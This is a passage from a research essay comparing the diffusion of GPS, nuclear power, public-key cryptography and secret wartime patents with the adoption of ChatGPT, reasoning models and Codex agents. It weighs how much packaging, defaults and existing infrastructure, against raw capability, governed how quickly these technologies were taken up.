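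When the United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, the receivers people already owned became far more accurate overnight, without their owners having to do anything. GPS had more than 4 million users at the time, according to the White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000). In the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000), a defence official called the change "essentially a software fix". A chatbot company does something very similar when it switches its subscribers to a better model.

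Even for these users, the benefit was smaller than the jump in accuracy suggests, because many had found ways around the error. One was differential GPS, in which a station at a known location measures the error in the signal and broadcasts a correction. By 2000, 34 countries had installed networks of radio beacons for this purpose, according to *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*. Car navigation systems could drift by a block or two, so some used software that matched the car's position to the nearest road. Owners of these systems could already navigate before the switch-off, which made the systems cheaper and simpler.

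People without receivers took much longer to benefit. In 2006, a Navteq survey found that 22% of American consumers had used some kind of satellite navigation, and TWICE reports that the share later reached 48%. New Atlas reports that the share in Britain, France and Germany rose from 26% to 53% over three years. So about nine years after the switch-off, roughly half of consumers in these countries had tried satellite navigation.

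According to *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019), wide use of GPS had to wait for faster and smaller chips, more memory, better screens, 3G networks and then smartphones, which took off after the first iPhone in 2007. Companies had sold a few cars with built-in GPS navigation since the early 1990s, and the first mobile phone with GPS appeared in 1999. In 2011, 35% of American adults owned a smartphone, and about half of those owners had ever used GPS on it for directions. Less than a fifth of all adults had therefore used a smartphone for GPS directions eleven years after civilian GPS became more accurate.

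GPS produced $1.4 trillion in benefits across ten American industries after the government opened it to private use in 1983, but about 90% of that came after 2010, according to RTI International's *New Report Reveals Economic Benefits from Private Sector Use of GPS*.

Limited accuracy was probably not what delayed GPS adoption for most people. Officials in 2000 expected the better signal to speed up adoption, but their own market figures suggest only a modest effect. One official at the White House briefing said the GPS market was already doubling every two or three years, and the forecast published the same day was for it to double in the next three.

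Device makers had some time to prepare. A 1996 presidential directive had promised to end Selective Availability by 2006, and Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) says many observers expected it to happen in 2003 or 2004. Only the timing surprised them, and civilians had already used the weaker signal for years.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power took much longer to reach civilians, despite heavy government support. The United States used atomic bombs in August 1945, but its first full-scale civilian power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, didn't start supplying electricity until December 1957. The Soviet Union had connected a small reactor to its grid in 1954, and Britain opened a larger station in 1956. Nuclear power supplied about 1% of American electricity in 1970, 11% in 1980 and 19% in 1990.

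Part of the delay was legal. After the war, Congress kept reactors and their fuel under government ownership, and private companies couldn't own a reactor until the law changed in 1954. The government also released the underlying knowledge slowly. Gross recounts that when the Patent Office lifted its wartime secrecy orders in 1945, officials kept patents from the bomb project secret.

However, secrecy can't explain the slow spread of nuclear power after 1957. Utilities already had grids and customers, but a nuclear station cost a huge amount and took years to build. It also needed a fuel industry, trained operators, a safety regulator and insurance. Coal stations already produced the same electricity, so a utility gained only if nuclear power was cheaper.

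Military reactors had to be redeveloped for civilian power stations. The wartime reactors made plutonium for bombs, and the later naval reactors that led to the Shippingport power station had to fit inside a ship, with cost a secondary concern. An AI system that a company had tuned in private to speed up its own research might need similar redevelopment before it suited a hospital or an insurer.

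### Public-key cryptography

Traditional encryption requires the sender and receiver to share a secret key before they can communicate. In public-key cryptography, the receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a different key private for decrypting it. Two strangers can then communicate securely without meeting or using a courier to exchange a key.

Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography before academic researchers did. James Ellis wrote an internal report in January 1970 on the possibility of what GCHQ called "non-secret encryption", and Clifford Cocks described a practical method in November 1973. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, calls Cocks's method essentially the same as RSA, which later became one of the most widely used systems. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson found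 a method very similar to the one Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976. GCHQ kept this work secret until December 1997.

By then its release made no difference to adoption. Ideas from Diffie and Hellman's open work already underlay the security protocols in general use on the internet, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepts the two groups made parallel discoveries. But the technology spread from the open version, which outsiders could read, test and improve.

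GCHQ doesn't seem to have gained much from its lead either. In December 1977, almost eight years after his first report, Ellis wrote that the idea was now being considered for possible applications.

Open publication of public-key cryptography didn't bring rapid civilian use. Most people first relied on it when they began shopping and banking online in the second half of the 1990s, about 20 years after Diffie and Hellman's paper. Few civilians needed it until they were sending private information across public networks. American export rules also held back private development and use of cryptography until 1996, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

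Like GCHQ, a company that withholds an AI capability risks someone else finding it and releasing it first. If that happens, the technology spreads from the rival's release date, and the period of secrecy doesn't affect how fast it spreads. A rival is less likely to get there first if the lead depends on vast computing power as well as an idea. Cocks's method was short enough for another mathematician to rediscover without special equipment.

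### What happened to 11,200 secret inventions

From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order applicants to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm national defence. Patent examiners passed sensitive applications to reviewers from four government agencies, and a recommendation from any one agency was enough for an order. Breaking an order eventually became punishable by two years in prison. The office issued orders on about one application in 25, in fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber.

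On 30 November 1945 the office cancelled nearly all the remaining orders at once. By the end of the year fewer than 800 were still in force, mostly on nuclear energy. This was unusually close to releasing everything at once, and it affected thousands of inventions rather than a few famous ones.

Gross couldn't simply compare secret patents with open ones, because reviewers had picked the more important inventions for secrecy. Instead, he used the fact that the secret patents shared a release date, so an invention from 1940 might have spent five years in secrecy and one from 1945 only a few months. For each filing year, he measured the gap between secret and open patents in the same technology class, then checked whether the gap was wider for the inventions that had been secret longest. As a further check, he used about 13,000 patents that reviewers had considered for secrecy but left open.

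The outcome was whether any later patent cited the invention, a sign that someone had developed closely related technology. Among applicants without a wartime research contract, secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely to be cited than comparable open ones. Secret patents from 1945 were about 6 points more likely to be cited, as one would expect if reviewers had picked important inventions. Patents that reviewers considered but left open showed no such pattern.

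Secrecy had no detectable effect on government research contractors, or on all applicants taken together. Contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, which may be why secrecy harmed them less. If so, an AI company could avoid some of the harm by giving trusted outside firms early access.

Most of the missing citations would have come from inventions filed three or four years after the original, which for a 1940 invention means 1943 and 1944, when it was still secret. Gross calls this a "lost generation" of follow-on work. In later years the long-secret patents received citations at about the same rate as the others, so outsiders did start building on them. But there is no sign that a burst of extra work after 1945 made up for the lost years.

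Gross also tracked words that first appeared in patent titles during the war, such as "radar" and "fission". In both books and patents, use of words from secret patents jumped in 1945 and stayed higher. The ideas seem to have spread almost at once, though the end of the war also let people write about many military subjects for the first time.

Products took longer. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 new chemical terms from patent titles, including 45 from secret patents.

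| Du Pont catalogue | Terms from secret patents that appear | Terms from open patents that appear |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 4% | 8% |
| 1944 | 0% | 9% |
| 1946 | 2% | 11% |
| 1949 | 7% | 12% |
| 1955–56 | 13% | 15% |

A few months after the release, only one of the 45 secret terms was in the catalogue. By 1949 the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant, and by 1955 it had almost disappeared. The secret terms never overtook the open ones, as they might have if firms had spent the war preparing products for launch.

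This is thin evidence about commercial use. It comes from one company and covers only 45 secret terms, so one extra term changes the share by two points. The result also weakened when Gross allowed for one-letter errors in the scanned text of the catalogues.

Two differences limit how far the study applies to AI. The secrecy orders stopped inventors from selling or licensing their work, and often left them unsure when they could. An AI company chooses its own release date and can prepare the product in the meantime, so it should do better than Du Pont's suppliers. But when a secrecy order ended, the patent could be published, revealing how the invention worked. An AI company can sell access to a model without revealing how the model was built, which would give outside researchers less to work with than they had in 1945.

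### Fit with what already existed

How fast these technologies spread depended much more on how well they fitted existing equipment and institutions than on the size of the technical advance. Nuclear fission was a far bigger scientific step than a more accurate GPS signal, yet it took decades longer to become common.

| Technology | In place at release | Still missing | Time to wide civilian use |
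|---|---|---|---|
| Better GPS signal, for people with receivers | Satellites and receivers | Nothing | Minutes |
| Penicillin | Factories, doctors, hospitals and pharmacies | More supply | A few years from 1945 |
| GPS navigation, for everyone else | Satellites and digital maps | Cheap devices and smartphones | About 9 years until half of US consumers had tried it |
| Public-key cryptography | Computers and early networks | Online commerce and looser export rules | About 20 years from open publication |
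| Nuclear power | Electricity grids | Power stations, a fuel industry and regulation | 33 years from the first US station to 19% of electricity |

The last column mixes several measures, so only the large differences mean much. Even so, the two GPS rows describe the same improvement on the same night. People who already had everything they needed benefited within minutes, while others waited years for products that had little to do with the signal.

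An AI release would probably divide users in the same way. People who already used chatbots would be like those who had receivers, while a firm that had never connected a model to its records would be more like a driver without a receiver.

These four cases can't show whether withholding the intermediate versions helps or hurts, because none has a comparison group that received the same gains gradually. Also, in the two cases where the technology spread quickly, many people outside the developer had already used it or a weaker form of it. Gross's study, which does have a comparison group, gives no sign that secrecy made inventions spread faster.

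### Famous successes and wartime money

Penicillin and GPS are well known because they succeeded, so they make secret technologies look more useful than they usually are. Gross's records are more representative. Of the 8,475 patent applications he identified under secrecy orders, a quarter had not led to a patent by 1979, mostly because the applicants had given up. Ten years after the release, 39 of the 45 secret chemical terms were still missing from Du Pont's catalogue. Most of the open terms were missing too, so this reflects how few inventions become products.

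War also changed how quickly technologies were adopted. *Innovation in times of Covid-19* (2022) suggests that the two world wars may have sped up technologies such as aircraft and computers through heavy investment and experience curves, the fall in costs as manufacturers make more of something. Penicillin benefited from both. The army would buy most of the output at almost any price, and the government could make rival firms share what they knew. In peacetime, a drug company would have had to raise the money, keep its methods from competitors and persuade doctors one at a time.

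Public money also mattered for GPS. In 2000 the American government was spending about $500 million a year on the system and provided the signal for free. AI companies also have enormous sums to spend, and can sell a new model at a loss to win customers. But they can't order their rivals to cooperate, and no army will buy 85% of their output while everyone else prepares.

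## The gap between the GPT-3 interface and ChatGPT

The better GPS signal reached receivers that people already owned, whereas OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 before there was a convenient interface for it. Outside developers could use GPT-3 from June 2020, but most people had no easy way to use such a model until OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT gained a million users in its first five days.

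ChatGPT's model was better than the first GPT-3, but not much better than the models developers could already use. Its launch is therefore close to a natural experiment on how packaging affects adoption, because the product changed a great deal with little change in capability.

### Two and a half years of developer access

OpenAI gave outsiders access to GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer's software send text to a model and get text back. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so developers usually showed it a few examples of the task they wanted done. They had to request access, and OpenAI required each application to pass a review before it went live (OpenAI, 2020). The company considered open-ended text generation especially easy to misuse, and a chatbot that responds to any request is a highly open-ended application.

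By September 2020, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of requests for access. Six months later, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 to generate 4.5 billion words a day, according to *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (OpenAI, 2021). But most people who came across GPT-3 did so inside another company's product, such as a search tool or a program that summarised customer complaints.

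In November 2021, OpenAI removed the waitlist, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start immediately (OpenAI, 2021). It had also improved the Playground, a web page for trying out the models.

In January 2022, OpenAI changed the default on its API to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 it had tuned, using people's ratings, to follow instructions. It had already been offering tuned models in beta for over a year. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example. Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might start explaining gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if continuing a list on a web page. InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon and took pictures. The raters preferred a small tuned model to an original GPT-3 more than 100 times its size.

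### What changed on launch day

*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) contains interviews with four people who had helped build ChatGPT, held three months after its launch. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that ChatGPT's raw capabilities on standard benchmarks didn't differ substantially from those of earlier models. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year.

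They were in a position to know, but they also had some reason to stress continuity, because the team had done little new safety preparation for ChatGPT on the grounds that similar models were already in public use. "The same basic models" could also have been tuned differently. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* quotes an account of two models on the API. The older one had learned from examples that people wrote or rated highly. The newer one, which came out at about the same time as ChatGPT, used full reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that score well on a measure of human preferences.

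Several things changed together:

| | API after the waitlist ended | ChatGPT at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Paid, beyond trial use | Free |
| Interface | Code, or the Playground | A chat page |
| Tuning | Following single instructions | Holding a conversation, asking follow-up questions, refusing some requests |
| Permission | Review before an application went live | None for ordinary users |

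For the tuning, OpenAI (2022) had trainers write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, then mixed these with the InstructGPT data. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, told Heaven that the conversational data had a big positive effect. The tuning still counts as packaging here, but someone who counts it as part of a model's capability would also call the launch a modest capability jump.

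ChatGPT also got more publicity, but OpenAI did little to create it. According to an account that Willison (2023) quotes, many employees didn't notice the launch. Some who did notice placed bets on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

GPT-3's writing also drew excited social media posts in July 2020, when OpenAI was still letting in selected applicants a few at a time, as *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* describes. Most people who saw those posts couldn't try the model. In December 2022, anyone who saw a ChatGPT screenshot could start using it within a minute and post a screenshot of their own.

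It's impossible to say how much each change contributed, because OpenAI made them all on the same day. But open access and a web page were not enough by themselves. From November 2021, people in many countries could sign up and type into the Playground, and nothing like the ChatGPT boom followed. Free use, conversational tuning and a format that people understood at once must have accounted for most of the rest of the boom.

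### How much of the delay was packaging?

Just under 30 months passed between the opening of the GPT-3 API and the launch of ChatGPT. Not all of that time was a delay in packaging the technology as a chatbot, because the models also improved. OpenAI could have launched a chatbot in 2020, but it would have used a weaker model. ChatGPT came from the GPT-3.5 series, which OpenAI finished training in early 2022. AIwire (2022) reports that the series was trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021.

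| Period | Length | What the public was waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 to November 2021 | 17 months | Open access, a better model and a chat product |
| November 2021 to early 2022 | 2–4 months | A better model and a chat product |
| Early 2022 to November 2022 | 8–10 months | A chat product |

The most defensible estimate of the delay due to packaging alone is 8 to 10 months, about a third of the total, because packaging was the only thing missing in the last part of the gap. This fits Leike's "almost a year".

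A longer estimate of the delay due to packaging is 22 months, about three-quarters of the wait between the GPT-3 interface and ChatGPT. OpenAI was already testing instruction-following models on the API by January 2021, and this estimate is right only if a chatbot built on one of them would have caught on. That cannot be tested now, but the earlier models were weaker, and Fedus recalled so many failed attempts at a general-purpose chatbot that he thought ChatGPT would probably fail.

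OpenAI spent some of the 8 to 10 months developing the chatbot, including writing the training conversations and several months of beta testing. But it also lost time because it didn't recognise the chatbot's potential. Forbes, quoted in Willison (2025), reported that the company shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on more specialised products. It returned to the chatbot in November, after those products failed to catch on internally. The final push to release took two weeks.

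There were early signs of demand in the private tests. Fedus told The Verge (2024) that about 10% of the early testers used the chatbot every day, and a colleague remembered two company founders who talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. A company building up capabilities in secret could run similar tests, but it could also misread them, as OpenAI nearly did, and put a very strong model into the wrong product.

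### Thirty million users or a hundred million?

The best-known figure for ChatGPT's early growth, 100 million monthly users after two months, comes from the investment bank UBS, which used data from the web analytics firm Similarweb (Hu, 2023, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*). UBS's estimate for January 2023 was higher, at 123 million unique visitors, according to Urgent Communications' *ChatGPT may be fastest-growing app of all time, UBS Says*. That was up 116% in a month, which matches the bank's figure of 57 million for December.

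The New York Times reported a much lower number at about the same time. Two people who knew the figures told the newspaper that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considers this number much more reliable because Similarweb estimates traffic partly from browser extensions.

The difference between visitors and users can't explain the whole gap, although one person may visit from a phone and a laptop, and another may look at the page and never sign up. ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023) gives 13 million unique users a day, while the other count is only five million daily visits. A site can't have more daily users than daily visits, so at least one count is wrong unless they come from quite different weeks. The count from inside the company is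 probably closer.

Even 30 million users in two months was remarkable. Instagram needed nearly a year to get its first 10 million, according to Picciano, in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*

### The objection to the chart

A widely shared chart compares the two months ChatGPT took to reach 100 million users with the much longer times older services took. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize this comparison in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter were of little use to people whose friends hadn't joined, so they were bound to start slowly. Spotify was invite-only at first, and Netflix charged a subscription for a limited catalogue. Pokémon Go and Threads, a social network that drew on Instagram's existing users, grew at least as fast as ChatGPT, though Threads later proved somewhat disappointing.

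Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is still that two months is too short for people to rework their jobs. They add that the chart covers only curious early users, and that growth slowed sharply once those users had all tried ChatGPT, which apparently went from 100 million users to only 200 million over the next year.

The argument about two months is right whichever user count is correct. The evidence for a sharp slowdown is weaker, because it compares an early outside estimate of 100 million monthly visitors with OpenAI's later counts of weekly users, a stricter measure. If ChatGPT had 30 million users in January 2023, its user count had more than tripled by that November.

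OpenAI's weekly figures also run well past the period that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss:

| Date | Weekly ChatGPT users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | Over 200 million |
| Mid-2025 | 700 million |
| October 2025 | Over 800 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion |
| December 2026 | About 1.2 billion |

The first two figures come from an announcement recorded by Willison (2024), and the October 2025 figure comes from Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* gives the February count. The two newest figures come from ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026) and Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026).

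Unlike Threads, ChatGPT held the public's interest after its launch. Its weekly users doubled in about ten months up to August 2024, then quadrupled in a little over 13, so growth sped up. If curiosity had been driving its growth, growth would have slowed instead. Growth has been slower since, and ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had hoped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026).

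The chart's defenders can fairly say that the early rush was the start of lasting adoption, though the first two months didn't prove that it would last. OpenAI also kept improving the models and adding features, so the later growth can't be credited to the way ChatGPT was originally packaged.

### What a finished product can skip

If a company released a large capability jump inside a finished product, users wouldn't have to wait as they did during the 8 to 10 months between GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT. They also wouldn't need practice with earlier versions, at least for casual use. Before ChatGPT launched, OpenAI had tens of thousands of developers on its API. Even if all of them had signed up for ChatGPT, the great majority of its first million users, who joined within five days, would never have used the API. Some had probably used GPT-3 inside another product, but that would have taught them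 little about talking to a chatbot.

OpenAI itself benefited from gradual release. It credited many of ChatGPT's safety measures to lessons from deploying GPT-3 and its coding model Codex, and those measures helped make ChatGPT fit for public release. A company that had released nothing would have to learn these lessons from private tests or its own staff.

ChatGPT's success has also removed much of the advantage that a single-step release might have had. In 2022 there was no widely used chat product to put a better model into. Now a company can add each new model to a product people already use, and OpenAI did something similar for its reasoning models when GPT-5 began choosing between models automatically. Developers can also respond quickly. After OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, a cheaper and smarter model, in 2024, the amount of text passing through its API doubled in about five weeks, as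 Willison confirmed with the company. Price and quality changed together, so the doubling can't be attributed to capability alone, but it shows how fast customers already connected to the API can respond to an ordinary release. A single-step release would save packaging time only if the capability needed a new kind of product and the company built that product before the release.

ChatGPT spread without requiring people to reorganise their work, since a person could simply ask a question, read the answer and close the page. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) studied the consumer version, which about 10% of the world's adults had adopted by July 2025. Work-related messages grew steadily, but other messages grew faster, rising from 53% to more than 70% of the total. The study excludes business subscriptions, where more of the use is presumably for work.

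OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that people use ChatGPT more the longer they have it, partly because they find new uses and partly because the models improve. About one weekly user in twelve now pays for a personal or business plan. But people can use ChatGPT, or subscribe to it, without otherwise changing how they work. Willison also noted OpenAI's claim that 92% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, were using its products by August 2024. Yet most executives in Yotzov and colleagues' later survey had seen no effect on jobs or productivity.

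## Usage records of capabilities that people have but do not use

ChatGPT made language models convenient to use, but many of its users don't use its strongest abilities. The best-documented example is reasoning. OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely adopted reasoning model, in September 2024 and released it in full that December (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, *State of AI*, 2025). Almost a year after the preview, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of subscribers to its $20-a-month Plus plan used a reasoning model on a given day.

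### The GPT-5 router

Before GPT-5, a subscriber who wanted reasoning had to pick the right model from a menu. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that switches to deeper reasoning when a question needs it (Fortune, 2025). Within days, the share of free users who used reasoning each day rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers rose from 7% to 24%, according to a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in Willison (2025).

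Changing the default increased use of the capability more within days than nearly a year of availability had. Users didn't have to learn which model suited which question, or even know that there was more than one model.

The Plus figures are the better evidence, because free users had less access to the strongest models before the launch. But even the Plus figures reflect several causes. GPT-5 was new and heavily publicized, and some people will have selected reasoning manually to try it out. Altman's measure also seems to count anyone who got a single reasoned answer that day, so it is a weak indicator of how much people relied on reasoning.

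With the router on, 93% of free users and 76% of Plus subscribers still got no reasoning on a given day. Perhaps they asked only easy questions, or OpenAI set the router to use its expensive models sparingly. Either way, people's failure to find a menu doesn't fully explain the old figure of 1%.

OpenAI released its reasoning models gradually, but most free users never tried the early ones, so for them reasoning arrived in one step in August 2025. If OpenAI had kept o1 and its successors private until then, these users would have missed very little experience with reasoning models, though developers and keen subscribers would have missed much more.

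### Why OpenAI switched it off

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. These users then got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu. OpenAI made the change "to maximize choice", according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Automatic switching stayed on for Plus and the more expensive Pro plan.

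The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* explains the rollback more fully, using WIRED's reporting. According to a person familiar with the matter, the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back once the technology improved.

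Better answers can still drive people away if they take longer, because users notice the wait but never see the worse answers that the fast model would have given. Suppose, for illustration, that reasoning adds a minute to each reply and makes a real difference to one question in 20. If ChatGPT reasoned about everything, a user would wait a total of 20 extra minutes for each improved answer. If the router chose only that question and one other for reasoning, the total would be two minutes.

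There are two rival explanations for the removal. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats it as a way to save money, since reasoning costs OpenAI more and free users pay nothing. The other explanation is that people disliked GPT-5 for reasons unrelated to speed. Many regular users complained that it had less personality than the model it replaced, which could also have reduced daily use.

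What OpenAI did on its paid plans makes impatience more plausible. In January 2026 it shortened the standard thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking after observing that "users prefer faster responses", and in February it shortened it slightly again. These were people who had asked for reasoning, or whose questions the router had judged to need it. (Shorter thinking saves money too, so this isn't proof.)

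OpenAI has since tried to reduce the wait. In August 2026 it gave free and Go users a "Think" button for harder questions, and in October it launched a version of GPT-6 in ChatGPT that can start answering while still thinking.

Defaults still largely determine which users get replies that involve reasoning. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) compared chatbots' replies in conversations about suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT's default model reasoned in 3 of 2,048 replies, while OpenAI's named GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, at their own default settings, reasoned in every reply. This is one very sensitive kind of conversation, so the proportions may differ in others.

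Developers, who usually choose a model for themselves, took up reasoning models much faster than ChatGPT users did. Aubakirova and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to hundreds of models. During 2025, reasoning models went from a negligible share of the text it processed to more than half. Their share of text overstates their share of requests, because they produce more text per request. OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, which also has a stake in AI's growth, produced the study. It still suggests that the slow uptake in ChatGPT wasn't inherent in reasoning. Developers can measure whether reasoning improves the answers, and often nobody is waiting for a reply.

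### OpenAI's measure of the overhang

The capability overhang is the gap between what released models can do and what people use them for. OpenAI tries to measure this gap in *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) by counting reasoning tokens. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write, and reasoning tokens are those a model produces while working towards an answer. Harder questions usually take more reasoning tokens, so OpenAI uses the count as a sign of how deeply people use ChatGPT.

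OpenAI found that among Plus subscribers, a "typical power user" (the 95th percentile) uses seven times as much reasoning as a typical user (the median). It left out other plans so that everyone in the comparison had the same access.

Part of the gap comes from some people using ChatGPT more. Power users got almost three times as much reasoning per message, which implies they also sent roughly two and a half times as many messages. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as much reasoning as the typical Plus subscriber and more than five times as much per message.

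Among more than 70 countries with large numbers of ChatGPT users, those at the top used three times as much reasoning per active Plus subscriber as those at the bottom. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages, ahead of many richer countries. According to the report's method note, the $20 monthly subscription takes a larger share of income in poorer countries, so the people who pay for it there may be unusually intensive users.

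A country can have very keen subscribers and still use AI mostly casually, as Pakistan appears to. *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026), which covers a wider range of uses, found that personal use dominated in all four countries, that coursework was about as common as work, and that people did not delegate a growing share of tasks to ChatGPT.

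### Why more tokens need not mean more value

A low token count may mean that people are using the right amount of reasoning for what they ask. Someone looking up when a shop closes, for example, gains nothing from a long chain of reasoning. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) reports a poll of American adults in which 58% of those who had used AI in the past week had used it to look up information, and 18% had used it for technical tasks.

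The count also depends on how companies build and tune their models. In the study of conversations about suicidal thoughts, the median reasoned reply used 48 reasoning tokens with Claude Sonnet 5 and 1,187 with Kimi K3, nearly 25 times as many. GLM 5.3 reached its output limit 351 times without writing a visible answer. When OpenAI shortened ChatGPT's thinking time in January, people asking the same questions as before would have appeared to use less of its capability.

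OpenAI is inconsistent about whether heavier use indicates more valuable work. *AI for human agency* concludes from power users' sevenfold use of "thinking power" that they can produce more economically valuable work. The later *Enterprise signals* calls tokens "an imperfect measure of business value", since a short response can be worth a lot and a long one very little.

OpenAI also has an interest in the result, because it earns more when people use its models more. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) announced the report together with an expansion of OpenAI for Countries, a programme through which governments can become OpenAI's partners and customers. Heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* calls the warning partly an advertisement and points out that the figures don't show that heavier use causes higher productivity.

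None of this makes the sevenfold difference false. Only OpenAI could have counted it, and it is large enough to need explaining. But it measures inequality between users rather than unused capability. If the median subscriber and power users both doubled their use, the overhang as OpenAI defines it would shrink, but the ratio would still be seven.

### Tools that employees have never tried

OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports a more direct measure, the share of people with a business account who have never used a given tool.

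| Tool | Never used by monthly users | Never used by daily users |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 19% | 3% |
| Reasoning | 14% | 1% |
| Search | 12% | 1% |

Heise objects that people who have never used data analysis may have no data to analyse. That is fair for some of the 19%, but lack of need is a less plausible explanation for the one in eight monthly users who have never used web search.

Almost everyone who uses ChatGPT every day has tried all three tools. This could be because regular use leads people to discover more, or because people with suitable jobs become regular users. After a new release, people would need more time with the product if the first explanation is right, or a reason to use it if the second is. The figures also count someone as having used reasoning after a single reasoned answer, even if the router chose it for them.

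The report links deeper use to bigger benefits. People who told OpenAI that AI saved them more than ten hours a week used eight times as many credits (the units OpenAI uses to charge for advanced features) as those who reported no saving. But the hours saved are the workers' own estimates, and people whose work is better suited to AI would both use more credits and save more time.

### Newer figures on agents

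By 2026, agents, which carry out tasks with files and software instead of just answering, had replaced reasoning as the main unused capability. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analysed use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026). All of them work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors, but they had access to records that outsiders cannot see.

| Group | Share of active users who used Codex in the past 28 days |
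|---|---|
| People with personal accounts | Under 1% |
| People with business accounts | 17.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Nearly all |

Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on capability, use would look similar wherever the same model was available. They attribute the differences in use to access to files and systems, managers' expectations, workers' skills and arrangements for checking results.

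The contrast between OpenAI and other organizations is clearest among lawyers, because writing software is not their job. In June 2026, the average legal worker with a business account outside OpenAI got 1.9% of their ChatGPT and Codex output from Codex. In OpenAI's own legal and recruiting departments, the share was close to zero in January, about 20% by early April and around 75% within another month. The rise coincided with training sessions and a company-wide push to use Codex. OpenAI's lawyers also had no usage limits and worked alongside the people who built the tool, so few law firms could expect the same result.

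The gap between firms has widened. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks business customers each month by how much output they generate per active user. In January 2026, firms in the top tenth generated 2.6 times as much as those in the middle. By June the figure was 8.3 times, though both groups had access to the same models. Much of the increase probably comes from agents, which use far more tokens than a chat does, and the firms in each group change from month to month. But better models don't appear to have made AI easy enough for ordinary firms to catch up.

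Simple use is spreading more evenly. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that countries with low use per head were gradually catching up in the second quarter of 2026. Independent data show that use is wide but fairly light. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of Americans surveyed used generative AI in May 2026. Nearly 90% of those users did so every week, but only a quarter used it every day.

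### Would a stronger model be used more?

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that hardly anyone used reasoning models until GPT-5 made the choice of model automatic, and they call GPT-5 a success for that reason. They take the earlier lack of use as support for their view that more capable models won't overcome the barriers to diffusion. If people don't use most of what current models can do, adding more capabilities should change little.

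OpenAI has since removed the router from its free plan, which complicates this account. The router raised use immediately, but apparently users still did not find the slower answers worth waiting for.

The opposing view is that people leave capabilities unused because today's models are hard to use. The user has to know which model to choose, how to describe the task, what background to supply and how to spot mistakes. Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker would need much less of this. The router is a small example: it chooses the model for the user, and use rose several-fold within days. People also seem to attempt more as models improve. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users gave it at least one task that an AI system estimated would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. Johnston and colleagues credit both better models and users' growing experience.

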